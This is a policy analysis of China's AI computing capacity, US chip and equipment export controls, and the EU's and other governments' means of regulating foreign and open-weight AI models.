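Chinese companies lawfully bought chips that include the H800s DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. AI chips rarely break, so nearly all the ones they bought should keep working for years.

President Trump allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025, but Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies had to wait several months before they could order any, and could then order them only for specific institutions and uses. The Chinese government wants its data centres to buy Chinese chips, so American licences alone don't determine how many H200s reach China.

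ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total computing power, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. One adds up the chips and comes to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other adds up the work that Chinese AI companies do and comes to 2.8 million, though its author admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

### Huawei's output and its memory

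Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia should sell about 5.9 million, and its chips are much faster. In computing power, Nvidia's chips would equal 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei's.

Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data very quickly. The 2026 estimate depends on where the memory comes from:

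| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore need foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Analysts expect CXMT, Huawei's main Chinese supplier, to put 100,000 wafers a month into HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, Chinese HBM alone would support only enough Huawei chips in 2028 to equal about 1 million H100s. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times that amount of HBM, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

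The forecast for 2030 is less favorable to Washington. If Chinese memory production grows as fast as the most optimistic estimates suggest, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would still be far less than Nvidia's output, but a regulator worried about one dangerous model should care more about the absolute number than about Nvidia's lead.

Huawei's chips are also weaker. The 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting thousands of chips in one system, though its software is less mature than Nvidia's and leaves more of the chips' capacity idle. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) reports that Huawei has moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admits that it can't make enough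 chips to meet demand.

Cambricon, another Chinese designer, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware points out that it too needs scarce memory.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

The best evidence that Chinese chips can train a large model comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. It says that it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checks whether this is plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion adjustable numbers but uses only about 48 billion for each piece of text, and it learned from more than 35 trillion pieces:

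6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meituan said that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of those would need about 33 days for the final training run, allowing for failures and slow connections. Meituan hasn't published the actual duration, but the figures are consistent. Independent tests put LongCat near Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well behind the leading models.

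The evidence on DeepSeek's V4, released in preview in April 2026, is weaker. Reuters reported that the company used Ascend chips for some of the training, which could mean the large first stage or the later adjustments, which take less computing power. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could run DeepSeek's models for its customers and handle much of the later training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for the first stage. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, still seem to save their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

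DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, equal to about half of Huawei's expected 2026 output of that chip. It intends to run models on them and has no current plan to use them for training, according to TechNode (2026). The choice makes technical sense given Cunningham's estimate that it takes about three 950DTs to match one Nvidia GB300 at answering users, but eight to ten to match it at training a leading model.

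Cunningham estimates that a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would need a final training run of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That run would take around 49 days (range 33 to 146) on 50,000 Chinese 950DTs, and about five days on 50,000 GB300s. Training such a model on Chinese chips is slower and more expensive, but possible.

### Controls on memory and chip factories

The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Before the restrictions took effect, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for 1 million to 2 million Ascend chips. A control on a part that buyers can store works only after they have used up their stock, which took about two years in this case. BIS left HBM out of its November 2026 control on data centres, as Morrison Foerster notes, but other rules still require a licence to ship it to China.

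The most damaging leak came from a manufacturer, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. The Decoder cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei got around the controls and obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies from TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and each Ascend 910C chip contains two, so with enough memory Huawei could have built about 1.45 million chips. By the performance figures in the US rules, those chips would amount to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China through 2025.

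The rule addresses this kind of failure by making factories presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. A factory can overcome the presumption if, for example, a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says narrowing these exceptions in November 2026 gives the government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. The change also seems to cover honest start-ups in places such as Singapore, because it applies to chip designers anywhere AI chips need a licence. McGuire welcomes the change and says BIS had not fully enforced the earlier restrictions on Chinese shell companies ordering AI chips from TSMC and Samsung.

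These controls depend on TSMC, Samsung and a few memory makers, which all have a great deal to lose in the United States. The controls can't stop a Chinese factory from making chips with Chinese memory for a Chinese designer.

### Chipmaking machines and the MATCH Act

Chinese chip factories still need foreign machines. Lithography machines use light to print a chip's pattern on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, so it has to expose the same layer several times to print fine details.

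The extra steps take time and spoil more chips. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. SMIC's best process also fits only half as many transistors into a given area as the process Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

However, SMIC doesn't lack capacity. SemiAnalysis forecast that it could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. For now, the machine controls mainly limit the quality of Huawei's chips, while the memory shortage limits their number.

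The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would tighten the machine controls by law. Members of both chambers introduced versions in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved one. The bill has four main parts:

- A ban on sending certain essential machines anywhere in China, whoever the buyer is. The original text named immersion DUV and cryogenic etching machines, but Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment removed the blanket ban on the second kind.
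- Special restrictions on all chip factories run by five Chinese companies. Rep. Baumgartner's office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* lists them as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies.
- A ban on servicing machines already in the restricted factories.
- A deadline of 150 days for allies to adopt similar controls. If they don't make progress in time, the Commerce Department must apply its own through the foreign direct product rule, according to Rep. Goodlander's office's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*.

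The servicing ban could have the largest effect because it covers machines China already has. American companies may not service equipment in China's most advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that servicing keeps engineers at the factories full-time, and mentions experts who think the machines would stop working within a year without it.

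ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would halt. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of these engineers in China, and a Chinese factory could offer them higher salaries if the two companies left. Spare parts would be harder to replace. A lithography machine needs a new laser from time to time, and the usual suppliers are an ASML subsidiary and a Japanese company. A Chinese laser maker might replace these suppliers, but nobody seems to know how well.

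The Dutch government objects to the bill for much the same reason that Europeans objected to the pipeline sanctions in 1982. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the government considers such control over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. ChinaTalk replies that Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years, whereas Reagan imposed his order on the Europeans without warning.

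The bill is not law and may not pass by the end of the year, though McGuire expects it to. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, considered the bill too broad and thought it might slip to 2027. The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington that week to argue against it.

Even a quick vote would affect training slowly. If the 150 days began at the end of December, the allies would have until the end of May 2027. Machines would wear out over the following months, and chips already in production would keep arriving for up to eight more months. A laboratory might not notice the difference until 2028, so these controls can't stop a training run that starts next month.

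### Linking smaller sites

A laboratory that can't get one large cluster can spread training over several smaller ones, as a Chinese company could with rented chips in five countries. This is easier inside China, because the laboratory can use its real name and the state can provide fast dedicated fibre.

Suppose two sites 2,000 km apart are training a model of LongCat's size. A 16-bit copy takes up 3.2 terabytes. Each site works alone for 500 steps of five seconds, about 42 minutes, before they combine their results. The time to send one copy depends on the line:

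- At 10 gigabits per second, about 43 minutes, which would roughly double the length of the run.
- At 1 terabit per second, about 26 seconds, which would add around 1%.

The distance adds only about 10 milliseconds each way. With enough fibre, the main uncertainty is whether a very large model learns as well when its sites exchange results so rarely. The DiLoCo experiments showed no loss of quality, but they used much smaller models. Google has said it trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, so the general approach works at scale with good connections.

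In December 2025 China switched on a research network that links computing centres in 40 cities with about 55,000 km of fibre. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by a data-centre contractor, repeats a claim that the network is 98% as efficient as a single site. By the calculation above, that is possible for some kinds of training, but it would be much harder if the chips had to exchange results after every step.

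Mixing chip brands is a bigger problem than distance. Cunningham notes that chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese makers use different software, connections and number formats, and that there is little public evidence of anyone training one model across several brands. The non-Huawei chips can still run experiments and serve users, which frees Huawei's chips for the main training run.

### How much time scarcity buys

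The length of a training run is:

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

The last figure is the number of seconds in a day. Take a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times LongCat's. With 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation:

10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 290 days

A million H100-equivalents would need about 29 days. The next table applies the formula to real sites, using Epoch AI's estimates. The calculations use 30% utilisation for the two Chinese sites, which is the level Huawei has reported for a large Ascend run, and 40% for the American one.

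| Site | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP | Days for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | 48 | 480 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 123,000 | 32 | 320 |
| VNET, Ulanqab, projected for late 2027 | 388,000 | 10 | 100 |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2 | About 1.2 million | 2.4 | 24 |

The difference is larger for a whole development programme than for the final run alone. Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of a programme's computing, because researchers first have to test designs and train smaller versions. A programme that used five times the computing of the 10²⁷ FLOP run would take four years on 100,000 H100-equivalents and about five months on a million.

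China could shorten this by giving one laboratory priority. All the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 could together finish the final run in about 44 days at 30% utilisation. Other laboratories would then have to wait, as would the customers those chips would otherwise serve. Scarcity therefore limits how many such runs China can do and how many people can use the results much more than it limits any single run that is a high priority for the government.

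#### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. In 2024, a team that included Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, or falling by a factor of close to three each year. At that rate, the 290-day run would take about 98 days if the laboratory started it a year later, and about 33 days if it waited two years.

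The delay from a shortage of chips is then roughly:

delay in years = log(shortage) ÷ log(yearly gain)

If a laboratory with a tenth of a rival's chips gets three times as much out of them each year, it could do what the rival does today after log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years. If it also doubled its chips every year, its yearly gain would be sixfold and the delay would shrink to 1.3 years. The rival will improve too, so the laboratory may stay behind the leaders indefinitely, but it may still reach any fixed level of ability, including a dangerous one, within a few years.

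Better algorithms also weaken rules that apply only above a fixed amount of compute. Cunningham estimates that training Kimi K3 took about a quarter of the 10²⁶ FLOP above which Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a model. A regulator using that threshold would have missed one of China's best models even if its developer had cooperated fully.

### What outsiders can detect

A large AI data centre is easy to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows Huawei's Horinger site from the first land clearing in October 2023, mostly with commercial satellite images. Moving fan blades leave coloured streaks in the images, so analysts can tell when the cooling towers are running. They also look for water vapour above the towers and cars outside. On this evidence, the first building was operating by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August, which raised the site's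 estimated capacity from 19,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. From the cooling equipment, analysts estimate that the site can now use about 170 megawatts of electricity.

The images show much less about what happens inside. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger site in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. An analyst can't tell from an image of the roof whether the machines are training a new model or running an old one, let alone whether anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities.

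Mismatched trade records are another possible sign of chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 90,000 smuggled chips at $35,000 each, but trade statistics don't identify the buyer.

Official figures help too. Trivium China (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaFLOPS of AI compute in May 2026, about 17% of the national total, and plans to expand more than tenfold. If the officials counted 16-bit operations, the national total implies that China had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents on its territory. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats outside data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because analysts can verify only some of them.

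A laboratory that wants to hide has to accept a slower run. The Ulanqab site uses about 1.8 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, a laboratory would need about 390,000 H100-equivalents and 700 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces, to complete 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. Over a full year, it would need only 107,000 and about 190 megawatts. It could split that load across ten linked sites of 19 megawatts each, which would look like ordinary data centres.

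A government can use detection to estimate how soon a rival might finish a very large run. Detection could also help verify an agreement if China ever signed one, but it doesn't give the government any way to stop the run. If Beijing refuses a request to stop, the only outside options left are sabotage and military force against a nuclear-armed state, and no rule about model testing could justify either.

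### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Supporters think the controls preserve a lead worth having. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei make this plausible. The council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's newer estimates, which imply that Huawei would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 sales with a thirteenfold increase.

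Critics reply that the controls force Chinese companies to build up their own industry. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called the move to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips, but some evidence suggests he is right that China is moving to domestic suppliers. He has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero, and Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power. CXMT's shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in July 2026, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. Hugging Face adds that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to make their models more efficient, and they have shared many of those methods publicly.

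The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, answers that selling Nvidia chips to China wouldn't slow Huawei much. Huawei already sells all it can make, and Beijing can create demand for Chinese chips by keeping American ones out of important facilities. The slow start of H200 sales supports this. But it also means American controls explain less of Huawei's growth than the critics suggest, since China would have backed its own chipmakers anyway.

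Three kinds of evidence would help decide between them. One is Huawei's output in 2027, after the foreign memory runs out. If it falls toward what Chinese HBM can support, the controls are working as intended, and if it keeps rising, China is replacing the memory faster than expected. Output alone wouldn't show whether the controls caused the replacement. To test that, economists could compare products the controls cover with similar ones they don't, as Egorov and colleagues did for Russian imports. If Chinese companies gained market share much faster in the controlled products, the critics would have a strong case. A third test would be whether Chinese orders for Ascends fall when companies can freely buy H200s, but Beijing would have to allow the purchases first.

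Both sides could be right at different times. The production figures suggest that the controls will leave China with much less computing power until at least 2028. ChinaTalk expects Chinese makers of etching and deposition machines to replace foreign suppliers much sooner than makers of lithography machines, so the long-run result may depend on lithography, which is very difficult to develop.

Neither outcome would make a Chinese laboratory follow an American safety rule. A laboratory short of chips may even test less, because testing uses chips it could otherwise train on. But its own government can order it to test. Since 2023 China has required companies to assess and register AI services they offer to the public, mainly to control the models' output. If Beijing added tests for dangerous abilities, it could enforce them at Horinger with its own inspectors.

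## Models deployed from abroad

A model that a Chinese laboratory trains at Horinger can have users in Berlin the same week. The laboratory can run it on servers in China and offer it to Europeans through a website or app, or publish the weights for anyone to download. In either case, the laboratory's chips are outside a European regulator's jurisdiction, but the regulator has authority over its own market, including the people and companies that use the model and the app stores, banks and internet providers they depend on.

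### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act applies according to where a model or its output goes, wherever the computers are. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text, which reaches foreign companies in two main ways:

- It covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots.
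- It covers foreign companies that supply or use an AI system if people use the output in the EU. If an agency in Manila uses AI to rank job applicants for a German employer, the Act applies to the agency even though the software never enters Europe.

A model offered for free, such as through a chatbot, still counts as placed on the market if the company acts commercially. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before release, so it does not restrict how a foreign laboratory trains a model that it never offers in Europe.

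The Act also uses training compute to identify the most powerful models. If a developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total to train a model, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks as well as document the model. The July 2026 amendments kept this threshold, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows.

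The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold applies wherever the chips were. By the estimates given earlier, Moonshot's Kimi K3, at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well over it, while Zhipu's GLM-5, at about 6.8 × 10²⁴, is below it. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is almost exactly at the threshold, so a small error in the estimate could put it on the wrong side. The Commission can't measure a training run in Inner Mongolia and has to rely on what the developer reports or publishes. It can also classify a model by its abilities, whatever the compute, and change the threshold as algorithms improve.

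A developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there. According to the AI Act article on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the developer has done the required paperwork, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the regulator's questions. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the regulator why. This gives officials someone to question in the EU, but the article doesn't require the representative to pay the developer's fines. Developers that publish their weights under a free licence don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

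### What the Commission can enforce now

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not compel anyone to follow them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the office gained on that date. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can back these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

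For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% of revenue would be more than €9 billion. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was about €90 million, so 3% would be less than €3 million and the €15 million limit would apply instead. That is about a sixth of Zhipu's revenue, which would be a severe penalty if the Commission could collect it.

The power to evaluate models could be the most useful for safety. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that, under the draft, the Commission could ask for the weights, the source code and access to the machines that host the model. A developer could give that access over the internet, so officials wouldn't have to enter a Chinese data centre. They would still need the developer to cooperate, and the Chinese government might forbid the developer to hand over the weights.

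The European Commission plans to start with technical talks with developers, which *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls its "first tool of choice", and to keep its formal powers for cases where talks fail. That approach suits companies that want to stay in Europe, and most of the developers concerned have signed a voluntary code of practice. The Commission's AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

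The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, left these powers in place but postponed other parts of the Act. The duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This gives the agency in Manila 16 more months to prepare. The amendments also put the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and clarified the Office's powers to inspect remotely and on site. On-site inspections work only where the company has premises in Europe, unless a foreign government agrees to an inspection on its territory.

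### Fines on a company with nothing to seize

Clearview AI is the foreign AI company that European regulators have the most experience of fining. The American company collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet without asking the people in them, and it sells police forces and government agencies a tool for searching the photographs. Five authorities fined it under European or British data protection law.

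| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to show that it had complied |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview's fines in euros add up to €95.7 million, and there is no public record of the company paying any of them. Carter reports in *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI £25.6M Over “Illegal Database”* that Clearview did not offer its service in the EU or the UK at the time of the Dutch fine. The regulators therefore had no European sales to threaten, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's fines. URM Consulting, in *ICO’s Appeal in Clearview AI Case Upheld*, calls fines on companies without British assets "practically unenforceable".

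The regulators have done better in court. In October 2023 a British tribunal ruled that the information commissioner had no jurisdiction over Clearview. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal accepted that British law could apply to the company's conduct abroad, but found that this activity fell outside the law's subject matter because Clearview worked only for foreign law enforcement and security agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling and sent the case back for a decision on the merits, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* reports that Clearview has since obtained permission to appeal, so the regulator's power to impose the fine remained in dispute more than three years after it was issued.

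A prosecution might worry Clearview's managers more. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria in October 2025. If prosecutors took up the case, the managers might have to stop travelling to Europe.

A developer that sells in Europe would find it harder than Clearview to avoid paying a fine, because a national court can enforce a Commission fine against its European bank accounts or money that European customers owe it. But the developer can challenge a Commission fine at the EU's Court of Justice, or a national fine in that country's courts. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over its handling of personal data, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

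The same authority had got more from OpenAI by threatening its access to the market. In March 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. OpenAI had a large market to regain and could meet the demands without rebuilding its product.

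### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Garante issued a similar order to DeepSeek, but the company responded differently. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory", ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation.

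By then the app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and DeepSeek said it had removed the app itself. The website still worked. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* notes that DeepSeek was restricting new accounts that day only because of cyberattacks.

Removal from an app store mainly stops new users. An app already on a phone usually keeps working, and anyone can open the same service in a browser. But Apple and Google have a lot to lose in Europe, so a regulator can expect them to follow a lawful order, and a developer that wants to grow needs their stores. South Korea used this pressure more successfully than Italy. DeepSeek suspended downloads in South Korea in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's urging, and the app returned in late April after the company changed its privacy policy. The website stayed open to Koreans throughout.

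The Garante next wrote to Aiip, an association of mostly smaller internet providers, to point out that DeepSeek's service was unlawful. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Italian law gave the Garante no basis for asking providers to block the site, so it did not ask, and the association said its members were blocking nothing. Italian law does make providers block pirated football streams within 30 minutes of a report, so they already had the technology. A parliament that wants its regulator to be able to order providers to block AI services has to pass a law first.

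Blocking would still have kept out only some users. A virtual private network makes a user in Milan appear to be in another country, and many people already have one. Most casual users won't bother, so blocking may be enough for a rule on consumer privacy, but it won't stop someone who wants a model to write malicious software.

A second Italian authority had more success with a smaller demand. The competition authority had complained that DeepSeek gave users too little warning about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that on 16 December 2025 the authority accepted the company's promises to improve the information and closed the case. It did not fine DeepSeek, but could fine it up to about $11.6 million if it broke its promises, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority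 closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

DeepSeek had said European law did not apply to it, yet it was negotiating with an Italian regulator before the end of the year. The most likely reason is that the request was small. DeepSeek could add warnings in a few days, whereas it could hardly run a chatbot for Italians without processing their data. A regulator may also have more success asking a foreign developer for test results than asking it to redesign the model.

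### Payments and public contracts

A government can order banks and card companies to block payments to a foreign developer. Nobody seems to have tried this on an AI company, but the United States used it against foreign gambling sites. A law of October 2006 forbade payments to illegal gambling sites, and PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, stopped taking American players almost at once. It was listed on the London Stock Exchange, so it had shareholders and a reputation to protect. PokerStars, which was privately owned, kept taking American players. In 2011 American prosecutors charged its founder and others, alleging that poker companies had disguised players' payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls.

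AI developers would probably divide in the same way. Zhipu, which has shares traded in Hong Kong and sells a coding plan, would lose income and might comply. A company that gives its chatbot away would lose no income from it, so it would have less reason to comply.

Governments can also refuse to use a model themselves. Some US departments have banned DeepSeek and other Chinese models, while American companies remain free to use them, according to Slashdot. Such a ban is easy to enforce because the government owns the devices and writes the contracts, and nobody abroad has to cooperate. It protects official data but does little to change the developer's behaviour unless the government was an important customer.

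A procurement ban reaches further if it also covers contractors. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and supermarkets may stop using a banned model for all its customers to avoid maintaining two versions of its product. But a contractor can easily breach such a ban by accident if it doesn't know which model the software it buys uses.

### Duties on companies that build on a foreign model

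A regulator can make the local company that deploys the model responsible for following the rules. For example, a German bank that uses a Chinese model to assess loan applications has a German address, a banking licence and managers in Frankfurt, all within the regulator's jurisdiction. If the Chinese developer never tested the model for safety, the bank can't provide the results, but the regulator can require the bank to run its own test or choose another supplier.

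The EU's rules do this only in part. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider, but only for the modifications, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the dividing line at roughly a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model like LongCat-2.0 that would be:

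10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A company adapting a model would need to run 758 H100s at 40% of peak speed for about four months to use enough computing power to become a provider. Companies that adapt a model to their own business usually need a tiny fraction of that computing power, so hardly any will become providers this way.

The guidelines are stricter where the foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU from its licence. If a European company builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. It may lack the documents to fulfil them, since only the developer knows what data the model was trained on. The rule gives European companies a good reason to avoid such models, which may be its main effect.

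### Downloadable weights

A developer that keeps a chatbot's model on its own servers can cut off a user or a whole country, but once it publishes the weights, it can't take them back. A model of LongCat-2.0's size downloads in about seven hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. It fits in the memory of about 40 H100s, or ten if the user compresses the weights from 16 bits to four. At $2 per chip-hour, ten H100s cost $20 an hour to rent.

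The Commission's power to have a model recalled therefore has little effect here. It could press the developer and the hosting websites to take down the files, but anyone who already had them could pass them on. In 2023, for example, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Copies continued to circulate even after Meta asked websites to remove them.

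Chinese developers publish many of their best models. The most detailed account of how Americans use them is a report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It found that companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the American ones. Its main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

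The chairs compare the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to replace. The comparison is only partly fair. They point out that a company can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products, which makes it much harder to trace than a radio on a mast. But they estimate that replacing the adapted models can take months, whereas removing Huawei's equipment has taken years.

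A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers also doesn't have to send its customers' data to China, which addresses the complaint behind Italy's order against DeepSeek but not worries about what the model can do or has learned to do. The chairs report that an American developer found Zhipu's newest open model able to build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at about the level of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. American developers have a commercial interest in such warnings, but the US standards agency, NIST, also judged the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks. Anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

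Zhipu is on the Entity List, but the list restricts only what others supply to the company, so Zhipu could still release the model and Americans could still download it.

Regulators can then enforce rules only on the users they can find. The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A hospital or power company could use the list to see what it was buying. A supplier that had renamed a model could leave it off the list, so officials would have to check some products themselves. These duties could work well on companies like Airbnb, which the committees could identify and question, but they wouldn't stop a criminal with a rented server. The report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September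 and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

The chairs also want the government to support an American open-weight alternative. This may do more than a prohibition to move ordinary businesses off the Chinese models, since they chose those models for price and quality. But nobody could recall a capable American model either once its weights were public.

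### When a state restricts its own developers

A government has much more control over foreigners' access to a model if the developer is in its own country. When the US Commerce Department demanded a licence for foreigners' use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Checking for a US address would not have been enough, since US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country.

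This enforcement was very fast. The department needed only one letter and no help from a foreign government, because Anthropic and its executives are in the United States.

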